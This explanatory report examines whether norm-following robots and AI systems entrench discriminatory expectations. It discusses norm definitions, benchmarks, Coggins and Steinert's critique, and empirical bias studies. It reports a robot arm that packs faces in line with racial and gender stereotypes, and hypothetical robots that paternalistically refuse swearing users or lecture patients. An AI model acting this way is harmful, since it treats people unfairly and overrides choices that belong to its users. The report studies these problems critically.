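# Do norm-following machines entrench discriminatory social expectations?

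## What are social norms, and how does a machine come to follow them?

Social norms are the informal rules of behaviour in a group, such as shaking hands with a new client, waiting your turn in a queue, or keeping your voice down in a library. People follow these rules because they believe that others do, and that others think they should too. Researchers have worked for about two decades on machines that follow such rules. A norm-following machine is a robot or other AI system designed or trained to act as a group's norms require. Many of these machines are social robots, which give the impression of understanding and responding to human social behaviour.

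Some norms are unfair. Groups have expected women to defer to men, older workers to step aside, and members of racial minorities to keep to certain jobs. A machine that learns to fit in with a group may pick up such expectations along with the harmless ones. How likely that is, and how much it matters, depends on what a norm is and how the machine acquires it.

### Two definitions

In an influential definition by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), a social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is the belief that enough members of the relevant group follow the rule in situations of a certain type. The second, a normative expectation, is the belief that enough members of the group think one ought to follow it, and perhaps that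 they will punish anyone who does not.

An office worker in London who dislikes touching strangers still shakes hands because everyone else there does and would find a refusal rude. The same worker would not have this reason in a place where nobody shakes hands. The group need not be unanimous. Each person has a threshold for how many others are enough, and these thresholds differ.

The definition does not include the worker's private opinion of handshakes. This matters for discrimination because, in a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society expected them to do, and less on what they personally thought right. Anything that changes beliefs about society's expectations, including a machine, could therefore change behaviour without changing private convictions.

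Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood start from attitudes instead. In their account, a principle is a norm in a group if and only if a significant share of the members hold attitudes that support it, such as a belief that one should comply or a readiness to blame those who don't, and a significant share know that these attitudes are widely held. The handshake is a norm in the London office because many people there think one should shake hands, and many know that this view is common. The norm's existence doesn't depend on whether anybody actually shakes hands.

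Gaus (2014), reviewing their book *Explaining Norms*, retells the thought experiment behind this choice. Imagine a people who all think it wrong to urinate in a public pool, who all do it, and who each suppose that the others refrain. Brennan and his co-authors hold that this group has a norm, though nobody obeys it. If a norm required actual compliance, the group would not have one. Bicchieri's conditions concern beliefs about compliance, which the swimmers do hold, though mistakenly. Gaus doubts that such cases should decide the issue, and values Bicchieri's model because experiments have borne out its predictions. The model is also practical for studying machines, because a researcher can ask people about each belief separately, before and after they deal with a robot.

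Neither definition requires a norm to be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives discriminatory norms against women and minorities as examples of harmful or inefficient norms, and cites experiments in which peer punishment sustained inefficient ones. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, describes people's ingrained habit of concluding that what is done ought to be done, even when the obligation rests on nothing more than long practice.

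### Laws, preferences and stereotypes

Bicchieri points out that social norms are often unspoken, that nobody can usually say when they began, and that people enforce them through gossip, ridicule or exclusion, as well as praise. Laws differ in that a state enacts them, spells out whom they bind and attaches formal penalties.

Norms also differ from preferences in that people demand that others follow them. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a coffee shop, where many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but do demand that others queue. A machine that only counted what customers do would have trouble telling the preference from the norm.

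Stereotypes are shared beliefs about what members of a social group are like (descriptive) or ought to be like (prescriptive). *Women at Work* (Heilman, Caleo and Manzi, 2023) describes how each kind leads to discrimination. The descriptive belief that women are caring but not forceful makes them seem a poor fit for jobs that people regard as male, so evaluators expect them to do badly and interpret the evidence to match. The prescriptive belief that women should be warm and should not dominate leads people to penalize women who take charge, even plainly competent ones. *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly* (Koenig, 2018) notes that breaking a descriptive stereotype causes surprise, while breaking a prescriptive one causes anger. People then hide the conduct that would anger others, which makes the stereotype look truer than it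 is.

Age stereotypes work similarly. *Age Specificity in Explicit and Implicit Endorsement of Prescriptive Age Stereotypes* distinguishes the belief that older people are slow and forgetful from the demand that they make way for the young and act their age.

A prescriptive stereotype is close to a social norm that binds only one group. A descriptive stereotype is not a rule, so a machine can have one even if its list of norms never mentions women or older people. Either kind counts as a discriminatory expectation when it disadvantages people because of gender, race, age or a similar trait.

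### How norms get into machines

The most direct method is to write a norm catalogue, a list of rules for a given setting. The judgement of experts goes in, often with documents; for a robot that assists nurses, Malle and colleagues suggest training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. Explicit rules come out, which a programmer can read and change. Malle and colleagues write each one as

$$N = \langle S, C, A, D_f, P \rangle$$

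where $S$ is the community, $C$ the context, $A$ the action, $D_f$ the force with which people demand or forbid the action (from −1 for the strictest prohibition to +1 for the strictest requirement), and $P$ the extent to which the community obeys. For the handshake, $S$ might be the staff of the London office, $C$ a first meeting, $A$ the offer of a hand, and $D_f$ something like 0.6. The robot then looks for the plan that violates the least. Efficiency enters as one more norm, with a force of perhaps 0.3, so that speed can lose to courtesy. The formula has no place for who objects to a norm or who bears its cost.

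Another way to collect norms is to survey many ordinary people instead of asking experts. Malle and colleagues recruited 80 participants online and showed each of them pictures of four places, out of a set of eight that included a library and a beach. Participants had a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or, in the other version, "not allowed to do here". The researchers merged answers with the same meaning and ranked them by how many people had given them, which produced a top-ten list for each place. Of the 80 leading prescriptions, 70 belonged to one place only, so a robot would need a new list for almost every place it enters. The survey question collects beliefs about what others expect, so respondents may list a rule even if they resent it. An organisation could also hold a vote, and the catalogue would then contain whatever most voters chose.

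With community feedback, the machine makes a proposal and people correct it. In the Norm Learning Game that Malle and colleagues designed, a person describes a scene, such as a supervising nurse wanting medication taken to a patient's room. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the person responds by naming a new context, adding a missing rule or changing a rule's force. The robot starts with a list of norms and uses these corrections to revise it. The designers hoped the game would also prompt the human teachers to notice biases in their own norms. They had not yet fully tested the model when they published it.

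Machines can also learn to imitate people from records of their behaviour. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle compares this with the way infants detect regularities and notice how sharply others react to a breach. Since robots don't spend years in a family home, Malle proposed training them on film and television, which preserve the manners of past decades as well as present ones. Prohibitions are also hard to learn by observation, because people who respect them rarely break them in view of the learner. The swimmers show the opposite problem, since a machine would find no rule in their conduct but could discover it at once by asking them.

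*NormGym (2026)*, a test for AI agents, focuses on learning from others' reactions. A newcomer pursues its own goals in a community and must infer the local norm from the other agents' behaviour and the public sanctions that follow violations. The test's 50 norms are arbitrary, so an agent cannot rely on what it already knows. An agent that does well has learned to avoid whatever its neighbours punish, regardless of the rule's merit.

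Another approach starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Such an agent may reach its goal in an offensive way, so researchers add a model of normal conduct. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues trained classifiers to label descriptions of situations as normative or non-normative. They used *Goofus & Gallant*, an educational comic strip about one boy who misbehaves and another who does everything properly. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), researchers used such a classifier to steer agents in text-based worlds towards acting as Gallant would. They acknowledged as a limitation that Gallant is an exemplary child of western society at the time of the comics. The strip dates from 1940, according to *Machine Learning Approaches for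 Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022). In later work, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025), models also had to name the principle that an action follows or breaks, which a human reader can then dispute.

Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. The norms a model learns are stored somewhere in its numerical parameters rather than in a readable list, and they show only in what it writes or does. A model's judgments can match common opinion closely. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms (2025)*, GPT-4.5 predicted how appropriate people would find the behaviour in 555 scenarios, and its predictions explained 89% of the variance in the average human ratings. But averages can easily hide contested norms, which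 a substantial part of the group rejects. If half the raters find an act entirely proper and the other half find it offensive, the average falls in the middle, just as it would if everyone were lukewarm.

### The case for norm-following machines

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued in their 2008 book *Moral Machines* that a robot with social tasks needs some way to acquire the norms of the place where it works. Malle, who has developed the idea of "norm competence" with the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and others, gives the fullest reasons for this. In the Robohub essay, Malle writes that norms provide guidance, predictability and coordination, and that a robot benefits from them in two ways. It can predict people better if it takes into account the rules that constrain them. People can also deal with it safely and comfortably if it follows the same rules, and few parents would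 let a robot mind a toddler if it didn't.

Malle and colleagues add an engineering argument that a robot cannot foresee every consequence of its actions, but norms let it use the community's experience to choose an acceptable one. Norms also distinguish between actions that look equivalent when judged by their results. A blunt message and a polite one deliver the same information, but only the blunt one gives offence.

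Malle argues that a robot should learn the norms of its community, just as a newborn does. This is the weakest step in the argument, because children grow up and challenge the norms they learned, and a hospital or a shopping street brings together people who never agreed on norms in the first place. The argument works well for queues and quiet wards, where nearly everyone benefits from knowing what to expect. It offers little help with norms that work smoothly but disadvantage some people, and critics of norm-following robots start with these norms.

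### How well present machines do it

A machine has to detect a norm before it can follow one, and machines do this unevenly. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to test embodied agents, which perceive a scene from a first-person view and plan physical actions in it. Each of the 550 scenarios sets an ordinary goal that the agent can reach acceptably or unacceptably, for example by using the crosswalk or ignoring it. The image contains the relevant clues, but the instruction does not mention the norm. The planners were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors.

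Without any hint, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. In the scenarios about washing used dishes and returning shared objects they reached the goal more than 60% of the time and never once complied. A broad hint, such as a mention of traffic rules, raised compliance across all scenarios to 43.9%, and a statement of the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro several other kinds of help:

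| What the planner received | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| A broad category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five general norms from a database of 150,000 entries | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A hint that a small second model wrote from the image | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

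The database hardly helped, but a plain description of the scene, with no rule in it, tripled compliance. So the planner's main difficulty seems to be recognizing that a norm applies, more than not knowing the norms. This would fit with GPT-4.5's success at rating behaviour, where the question is already about what is appropriate, though the models and tasks differ. Planners given the exact rule also made another kind of error more often. They sacrificed either the goal or the norm to satisfy the other in 21.9% of trials, up from 6.8% without a hint.

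These are short tasks in synthetic scenes, and Zhao and colleagues warn against treating their norms as universal. Few people would dispute most of the norms, although one of the eleven task types, giving priority to an elder, already treats people differently by age. The agents' low scores don't show that they would avoid discriminating. An agent that overlooks an unspoken rule about dishes may still act on a descriptive stereotype from its training data, because it doesn't need a rule to do so.

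### Three meanings of "entrench"

People who worry that norm-following machines entrench discriminatory expectations may mean that the machines reproduce those expectations, strengthen them in people, or make them last longer. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

A machine reproduces an expectation when its behavior or output follows that expectation. Researchers can check this without studying how people react to the machine, by giving it pairs of cases that differ only in gender, race or age and comparing the results. A receptionist robot would fail such a test if it offered its hand to male visitors but only nodded to the women beside them.

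Showing that a machine strengthens a social expectation requires evidence of a change in people. The natural test is to randomly assign participants to a machine that follows the expectation or to an otherwise identical one that does not, and then measure what they believe others do and what they believe others approve of. A convincing study would also measure how participants treat other people afterwards and whether the change outlasts the session.

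A machine prolongs an expectation if the expectation survives longer than it would have without the machine. This can happen even if nobody's convictions grow stronger. People who have privately given up a norm may see a machine still following it and conclude that everyone else still cares, an error that social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. To demonstrate this effect, researchers would need to follow similar communities over years, some with the machines and some without. A simulation can show only that the mechanism is possible. Researchers would also need to account for earlier trends in stereotypes. Heilman and colleagues cite an analysis of American opinion polls from 1946 to 2018, in which the perceived gap in competence between men and women faded, the belief that men are more assertive and ambitious barely changed, and the belief that women are more caring grew. Almost all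 of that happened before social robots or chat assistants were common, so a stereotype that persists alongside the machines may do so for reasons unrelated to them.

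## Why might a machine that follows norms well still treat people unfairly?

Tests of norm-following machines usually measure compliance. NormAct, by Zhao and colleagues, does not score whether a norm is fair, so a machine could score perfectly and still do harm if the test's norms were less benign.

The philosophers Coggins and Steinert (2023) made this case in *The Seven Troubles with Norm-Compliant Robots*, which is also a chapter of Coggins's thesis, *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots* (2024). They object to a common inference in robotics, stated in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019), that because no human community can exist without norms, robots that enter human societies must conform to norms too. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) likewise treats the ability to reason about norms as essential if people are to accept robots. In Tufts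 Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), Matthias Scheutz argues that roboticists should speak of "norm alignment" when discussing how to keep machines in line with human values.

Coggins and Steinert answer that people often follow norms that they don't endorse, or that hurt others. A community's need for norms in general therefore doesn't show that any particular norm is worth copying. They list seven troubles:

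- Norm biases: the people who choose a machine's norms mistake the habits of their own group for everyone's.
- Paternalism: a few people decide which norms others should follow for their own good.
- Tyranny of the majority: most users choose a norm, and the rest have to live with it.
- Pluralistic ignorance: people profess a norm that they privately reject, because they think everyone else supports it.
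- Paths of least resistance: people keep following a norm that they have agreed to drop, because it is familiar.
- Outdated norms: the machine keeps to a norm that its community has abandoned.
- Robot-induced norm change: people adopt new and possibly worse norms in order to live with the machine.

A robot can change the norms of the people around it even if its own norms are excellent. Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot that has a good nurse's bedside manner but can't give medicine or handle an emergency. Patients would have to learn not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses would have to learn not to leave patients alone with it for long. Some patients and nurses might prefer the ward as it was.

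Norm biases, paternalism, tyranny of the majority and paths of least resistance all concern how people choose a machine's norms. Put as numbered premises, the argument about that choice runs as follows:

1. A norm-following machine acts on norms that it gets from people, who may be experts, voters, teachers or simply the people it observes.
2. Each of these sources can supply a norm that is unfair to some of those whom the machine deals with.
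3. A machine that acts on an unfair norm treats those people unfairly, however well it follows the norm.
4. Following norms does not in itself include a check on whether they are fair.
5. Therefore a machine can follow norms well and still treat people unfairly, and its makers cannot take compliance as proof of good conduct.

Most of Coggins and Steinert's examples support premise 2.

### Norm biases: the receptionist and the veil

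Coggins and Steinert begin with an example of a harmless mistake. Dutch friends of different genders commonly greet each other with three kisses on alternate cheeks. A British visitor who doesn't know this may hold out a hand just as the other person leans in, which embarrasses them both.

A robot could make the same kind of mistake with worse results. Suppose a company in western Europe wants a robot receptionist, and asks people who work in or study the service industry what a good receptionist does. Most of them are Christian or irreligious western Europeans. Their list includes the local expectation that people uncover their faces when they enter a workplace, so the robot politely asks visitors to take off scarves and sunglasses. Most visitors comply without thinking about it, but a Muslim woman who covers her face for religious reasons may feel insulted by the robot and its owners. Coggins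 and Steinert write of women who wear a hijab, but a hijab normally leaves the face visible, so their example fits the niqab, a veil that leaves only the eyes uncovered.

The experts described a norm of their own community, but the robot applies it to everyone who enters. In the notation of Malle and colleagues, the mistake is in $S$, the community.

Suppose a robot makes the same request of a man in a ski mask and a woman in a niqab. This is unfair if the request burdens the woman more, which lawyers call indirect discrimination. A paired test would expose a robot that shakes hands only with men, but it could easily miss this unfairness because the robot treats both people the same way. The robot also says nothing demeaning. In *AI, Normality, and Oppressive Things*, Lin and Huang argue that critics have concentrated on systems that openly demean or stereotype marginalized groups, and should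 pay more attention to systems that shape people's social assumptions in subtler ways.

The robot not only follows a norm but also enforces one on visitors. If it only greeted people, the woman in the niqab would have nothing to object to. But designers may well want enforcement. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz suggest that people could come to expect machines to sanction people who violate norms, to keep work and movement coordinated in places such as train stations.

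The company could instead adapt the robot's manners to each visitor, but Lena Fiedler's *What's Appropriate?!* explains why this is risky. Her conclusions are close to those of Coggins and Steinert, whom she doesn't cite. A robot with one fixed set of norms favours the group the norms came from, but a robot that adapts has to guess who is in front of it. Fiedler imagines one that speaks German to elderly women but assumes that a person of colour speaks English. To excuse only Muslim visitors, the receptionist would need a stereotype of what Muslims look like. The company could avoid the guesswork by excusing anyone who declines, but somebody has to notice the problem before they can write that exception.

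### Paternalism: norms for other people's good

Experts who know everyone's customs may still impose norms on people who never agreed to them. Coggins and Steinert rely on the liberal principle, which they trace to John Stuart Mill, that people may live as they choose so long as they harm nobody else. Paternalism means overriding such choices for the person's own good. They use their own careers as an example. Academic philosophy requires years of expensive study and offers few jobs, so a well-meaning acquaintance might have tried to stop them from enrolling. They argue that the acquaintance would have wronged them, even if they had ended up happier.

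People who draw up a norm catalogue will tend to include norms they believe do people good. Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word, which forces its users to avoid swearing. They argue that, slurs and hate speech aside, swearing harms nobody, so the choice belongs to the users. They also describe robots that stand in for doctors or nurses and tell patients to lose weight without consulting them, and robots that employers or government agencies use to press people to follow norms they don't accept.

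The swearing robot is a doubtful case of paternalism, because its maker may want to protect the company's reputation or spare bystanders rather than act for the user's own good. The weight-loss robot fits the definition much better. Paternalism can also become discriminatory, because people are quickest to overrule those they consider less capable. A care robot that told only its older users to stay indoors after dark would be following a well-meant norm but denying them a freedom that younger adults have.

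The people who choose a robot's norms may not be experts on norms. Tanqueray and Larsson (2023), in *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting*, studied developers of social robots and found a lack of clear legal involvement, which leaves much to the developers. Existing law wouldn't help them much with manners. Fiedler notes that robots in traffic may use sound only as a warning, so a robot on the street needs a special permit even to greet people.

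Commercial pressure can also affect which norms developers choose. Larsson, Liinason and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Socio-Legal Robotics*, cite Selma Šabanović's research on Japan, where roboticists are expected to reproduce conservative social values so that consumers will accept their robots. A developer in that position is guessing what will sell, which may be neither what is good for users nor what they would choose.

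### Tyranny of the majority: 51 votes to 49

Letting users choose the norms, which would seem to solve the problem of paternalism, can still leave many of them with norms they reject. Users could choose by answering surveys, correcting the robot as it works, or programming it themselves. Coggins and Steinert compare all of these methods to elections. If 51% of users want the robot to follow a norm and 49% don't, it will behave improperly in the eyes of almost half the people who helped to program it, whichever it does. They compare this with the British referendum of 2016, in which 51.89% of voters chose to leave the European Union and the other 48.11% had to accept the result.

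If an organization demanded a much larger majority, there would be fewer losers, but the winning norm wouldn't be any better. Coggins and Steinert cite Alexis de Tocqueville's observation in 1835 that democracies tend to disregard minorities, and Mill's "dead dogma", a belief that people accept because hardly anyone questions it. The handshake may be a mild example, since most people in English-speaking countries keep to it even though it spreads germs and makes people touch strangers.

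Coggins and Steinert's grave examples are racial segregation and the denial of the vote to women. White Americans generally endorsed segregation for much of the country's history, and people in nominally democratic countries typically considered women mentally unfit for politics until the early twentieth century. Coggins and Steinert argue that if people at the time had voted on these practices, a majority would probably have kept them. A robot that took its norms from such a vote would have had a democratic mandate to enforce segregation.

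In these historical cases, the majority was unjust, and the people with most at stake also had little or no say. Women, for example, could not vote on their own suffrage. A hospital would repeat that exclusion if it asked its staff but not its patients about a robot's norms, and it could fix this by asking patients too. The 51 to 49 split would still be a problem even if everyone took part.

This problem becomes more serious when a robot needs many norms. For example, a tenth of a building's users might share a religion, and all the users might vote on 20 norms. If people's opinions on one norm are unrelated to their opinions on the others, most people will win some votes and lose others. But if the religious minority regularly wants something different from everyone else, it may lose all 20 votes, even though each result would look reasonable on its own.

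### Paths of least resistance: the voice that gives orders

People who sincerely reject sexism may still pass sexist norms on to a robot out of habit. Coggins and Steinert take the phrase "path of least resistance" from the sociologist Allan Johnson, who compared such norms to a familiar route through a city. People take it without thinking, even if there may be a better one, because finding another way takes effort.

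Coggins and Steinert give the example of a company where almost everyone agrees that male and female leaders deserve equal treatment. But staff listen less carefully when a woman gives instructions, or disparage her behind her back. Colleagues who notice say nothing, because a complaint would cause friction. When the company asks its staff how its new robots should behave, they recommend a masculine voice for a robot that gives orders and a feminine voice for one that does communal tasks. Coggins and Steinert argue that these robots would reinforce the idea that men make better leaders, which the company wants to abandon. The employees' habits haven't caught up with their beliefs. Pluralistic ignorance is not the cause, because they have told each other what they think.

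Role congruity theory helps to explain why the masculine voice would seem the natural choice. In *Role Congruity Theory of Prejudice Toward Female Leaders*, Eagly and Karau (2002) argue that people expect women to be communal, such as caring and deferential, but expect leaders to be agentic, such as assertive and dominant. This clash leads to two forms of prejudice. People see women as less suited to lead, which parallels the effect of descriptive stereotypes, and judge a leader's behaviour less favourably when it comes from a woman, which parallels the effect of prescriptive stereotypes.

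Both forms could affect the choice of a robot. Staff who think of leadership as masculine would find a masculine voice more suitable for giving orders. The same orders might sound bossy in a feminine voice. Coggins and Steinert expect that some employees would complain about a robot with a feminine voice without noticing that the complaint conflicts with their own commitment to fairness.

Solid evidence shows that people associate leadership with masculinity. *Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?* (Koenig et al., 2011) combined three lines of research. In the studies that used a scale from feminine to masculine, ratings of leaders averaged 0.92 standard deviations to the masculine side of the midpoint, which is a large difference. The association had weakened over time, and it was weaker among women than among men, in education than in other fields, and for mid-level positions than for senior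 ones. The pull towards a masculine robot voice may therefore be weaker in a primary school than in a boardroom.

The evidence that people penalize assertive women is more mixed. *Servant versus Directive Leadership and Promotability* (2023) cites research in which evaluators found assertive women less likeable than assertive men and were less inclined to hire them, but also more recent research in which assertive women had an advantage in promotability. *Servant Leadership Through a Gendered Lens* (2026) points out that role congruity theory doesn't fully explain how people form impressions of a leader, because they judge several qualities at once, not only whether the leader fits a role.

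Eagly and Karau's theory is about women, so applying it to robots assumes that people extend gender roles to a machine with a gendered voice. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested this with computers whose only gender cue was the voice. Participants responded in line with all three stereotypes tested, though the sample was only 40 people. It is less clear that people would resent a robot that departs from the stereotype. Larsson and colleagues cite a study in which robots gained credibility by breaking gender norms, regardless of the participants' gender, cultural context or earlier biases.

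### Testing the premises

Premise 1, that a norm-following machine gets its norms from people, is almost true by definition. But designers can also give a machine rules that don't depend on local norms, such as legal requirements or a ban on asking visitors about their clothing. The argument applies only to the extent that norms, rather than such rules, determine what the machine does.

The examples support premise 2 well as a claim about what can happen, because one plausible case of each kind is enough to show that experts, voters or well-meaning colleagues can supply an unfair norm. Coggins and Steinert sometimes go further, as when they write that the receptionist's catalogue will "almost certainly" contain biases, but hypothetical cases can't show how often people supply unfair norms. Many of the norms that robots need are conventions that disadvantage nobody, such as keeping to the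 usual side of a corridor. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) points out that there is no inherent reason to prefer driving on the left or on the right, but following the local rule helps to prevent conflicts.

Premise 3 holds for the receptionist, because the robot itself makes a request that one visitor can't easily grant. It is harder to apply to the robot with the masculine voice, which reproduces a stereotype but doesn't refuse a woman anything or give her worse service. Any harm depends on whether her colleagues take women less seriously as a result. Coggins and Steinert assert that the robots would reinforce the stereotype, but they draw on research about how people treat one another and report no experiment of their own with robots.

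Premise 4, that norm-following includes no check on fairness, faces the most serious objection. Many communities have norms against discrimination, and a machine that followed all of a community's norms would follow those too. Under Malle and colleagues' method, if a norm of equal treatment had a force of 0.9 and a habit of giving authority a masculine voice had a force of 0.3, the norm would override the habit.

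For this to work, however, the robot has to recognize that the choice of a voice is a matter of equal treatment. NormAct's results suggest that present machines have most difficulty noticing when a norm applies. A robot that learns by watching the staff has a further problem, because it sees their habits and not their declared principles. And a segregated town might have no norm of racial equality for the robot to find. So norms against discrimination can provide the missing check only in communities that have them, and only if the machine applies them to the right cases. Somebody also has to decide how much weight each norm gets, and Larsson and colleagues warn that the process of deciding which norms a machine aligns with is far from neutral or democratic.

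Another objection is that machines can discriminate without following any norms. Larsson and colleagues cite research on commercial facial-recognition systems that were much less accurate for women's faces and for dark skin. A machine that ignores local customs can also burden some people more than others. In *Make Room for Robots*, Moe and Andrews (2026) quote a pedestrian in Chicago who met a delivery robot with its headlights on and "instinctively got out of its way". Someone with a walking frame might not be able to do that, and would be better off if the robot followed the ordinary norm of giving way.

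Coggins and Steinert don't compare norm-following robots with robots built on some other principle, so they can't show that the alternatives would be fairer, and they don't claim to. They say that developing norm-compliant robots is worthwhile and should continue, but that researchers should draw on social science and consult the people whom a robot's norms would affect, including marginalized groups.

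## How do discriminatory expectations get into machines that learn from people?

Coggins and Steinert based their argument on imagined robots. Other researchers have measured unfair treatment in working systems, most of which learn from human behaviour or writing instead of a written catalogue of norms. Such a system can treat people unfairly without anyone choosing an unfair norm for it. People act or write in a biased way, developers train a model to predict what people would do or write, and a robot or assistant acts on the prediction.

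Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, describe a tool that Amazon built to pick out strong job candidates from their CVs. Amazon trained it on past hiring decisions. An applicant's gender helped to predict those decisions, so the tool favoured men. Training rewards accurate predictions, and an unfair pattern in people's behaviour can improve accuracy just as much as a fair one.

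### Biased samples and biased norms

Developers often respond to bias by collecting more data. This works if the existing data misrepresent how people behave or leave some people out. Hurtado and colleagues imagine a shopping-mall cleaning robot whose training data included nobody with a mobility impairment. The robot would misjudge where a slow walker was heading and get in the way. Adding recordings of slow walkers to the training data could fix this.

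More data doesn't help if the behaviour itself is biased. Suppose a robot learns from video of pedestrians how much room to leave, and ends up keeping a larger distance from Black people than from White people. The extra distance it learns, $\hat{g}$, has three parts:

$$\hat{g} = g + b + e$$

Here $g$ is the extra distance that pedestrians in general actually keep, $b$ is the distortion from filming an unrepresentative set of people or places, and $e$ is random error. A hundred times as much video would cut $e$ to roughly a tenth, and better sampling would remove $b$, but neither would change $g$. If pedestrians keep 14 centimetres more distance from Black people, a robot that learns from perfect data will do the same. For the robot to behave differently, somebody has to decide that the difference should be zero, which can't be learned from recordings of pedestrians.

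### How much room people leave one another

The figure of 14 centimetres comes from a field experiment with 3,552 pedestrians in two New York City neighbourhoods. On average, they walked farther around a pair of young Black men than around a pair of young White men, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that reports on academic research. Frese's *Report for the Nature Human Behaviour Mass Reproduction Initiative* gives the average deviation as 3.43% of the sidewalk's width, or about 14 centimetres on a sidewalk four metres wide.

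The finding is uncertain, however. Legewie, Shiffer-Sebba and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "Seeing racial avoidance on New York City streets"*, found opposite patterns on different streets. Their pooled result was statistically significant under one method of calculating uncertainty but not under another.

Evidence about gender is just as uneven. In *Invisible walls*, Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues (2026) studied the norm against walking between two people who are talking. They placed pairs of actors on busy university paths and recorded who walked between them and who went around. In one experiment, the odds of a pedestrian walking between two women were about twice the odds for two men. In another, a single actor stood in front of a sign or a mural, and the actor's gender made no difference.

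A robot that imitated the pedestrians in the first experiment would interrupt women more often than men, while one trained on the second would not. Imitation can pass on an unfair norm of spacing, but what the robot learns depends heavily on where the pedestrians it imitates walk. Since the studies' results conflict even on the direction of the racial difference on some streets, nobody can say how biased a typical imitating robot would be.

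Designers can also build a spacing norm directly into a robot. Hurtado and colleagues examine a published navigation model that draws a zone of personal space around each pedestrian, based on the person's gender, distance from the robot and familiarity with it. The model's rules never allow the nearer of two zones for women. The robot adjusts to people's emotional reactions, but only by changing the familiarity part of the model, so it would not come closer to women however warmly they responded.

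The designers may have meant to be considerate, but Hurtado and colleagues argue that even if women prefer more distance from other people, they may not want it from a robot. A guide robot with this model might keep so far from a woman that it loses contact with her. This model is simple to fix because a developer can see the gender input, delete it and retrain the model, but a robot that has learned by imitation has no such input to delete.

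For these robots, Hurtado and colleagues propose a second stage that they call relearning. The robot keeps a log of its own conduct, including its speeds, distances and collisions, and a program sorts the records into clusters of similar encounters. It then measures how strongly each cluster is related to a protected characteristic such as race. If

$$D_{k,n} > u_n$$

where $D_{k,n}$ is the strength of the relation between cluster $k$ and characteristic $n$, and $u_n$ is a threshold, the system raises an alarm or reduces the robot's reward, so that further training pushes it away from the biased behaviour.

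This supplies the judgement that imitation lacks, but people still have to set the threshold and decide which differences are acceptable. Hurtado and colleagues accept a robot that moves more slowly around older adults, but not one that changes its speed according to race. The robot may also need to guess people's race or gender to check itself. To reduce this problem, they suggest it could flag suspicious clusters without demographic data and leave the rest to a human analyst. Their argument for relearning uses hypothetical scenarios, which cannot show how well the method would work on a crowded street.

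### The robot arm and the "criminal" block

In the best-known experiment on stereotypes in robots, the bias came from captions on the internet. *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) tested a robot arm that used CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained on captioned pictures from the internet to match images with text. The arm's developers had trained it by imitation on ten tabletop tasks and used CLIP to connect the words of a command with the objects in view. This let the arm handle objects it had never seen, but it also gave the arm whatever associations CLIP had learned about people.

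Hundt and colleagues ran the test in simulation. They covered blocks with passport-style photographs from a set of 597 people, who had classified themselves as Asian, Black, Latino or White and as female or male. Each of the 1.3 million trials began with two blocks on a table, showing people from different groups. The robot received one of 62 commands, such as to pack "the doctor block", "the criminal block" or "the person block" into a brown box. It had up to three moves and could pack one block, both or neither.

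Across all commands, the robot packed blocks with men's faces in 50% of runs and blocks with women's faces in 40%. It packed White faces in 50% of runs, and Asian, Latino and Black faces less often. Hundt and colleagues then compared particular commands with the neutral "person", using the rate for White men as the yardstick:

- For "criminal", the robot chose Black men about 10% more often.
- For "janitor", it chose Latino men about 10% more often.
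- For "doctor", it chose women of every group less often.
- For "homemaker", it chose Black and Latina women more often.

The overall gap between men and women could come partly from a biased sample, if CLIP's training data had too few pictures of some groups for it to recognize them well. Poor recognition would not explain why the choices shifted with the job or crime in the command. Those shifts follow descriptive stereotypes, which CLIP could have learned from an accurate sample of what people post online. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which CLIP's biases grew worse as developers scaled it up.

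Hundt and colleagues counted any statistically significant difference between groups as a stereotype. With 1.3 million trials, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than whether it passes a significance test. A 10% shift is modest for a single choice, but it could add up in a warehouse that handled thousands of items a day.

A photograph of a face can't show whether somebody is a criminal or a doctor, so the robot should have left both blocks alone when given such commands. It did so in 33% of trials. Hundt and colleagues note that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have scored 100%. But the arm had learned to pack things and had no way to question a command. OpenAI had also ruled out deployed uses of CLIP in its documentation. The experiment tested one method, now several generations old, and used American racial categories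 and no nonbinary people. Still, it established that stereotypes in web captions can affect a robot's movements without anybody intending it.

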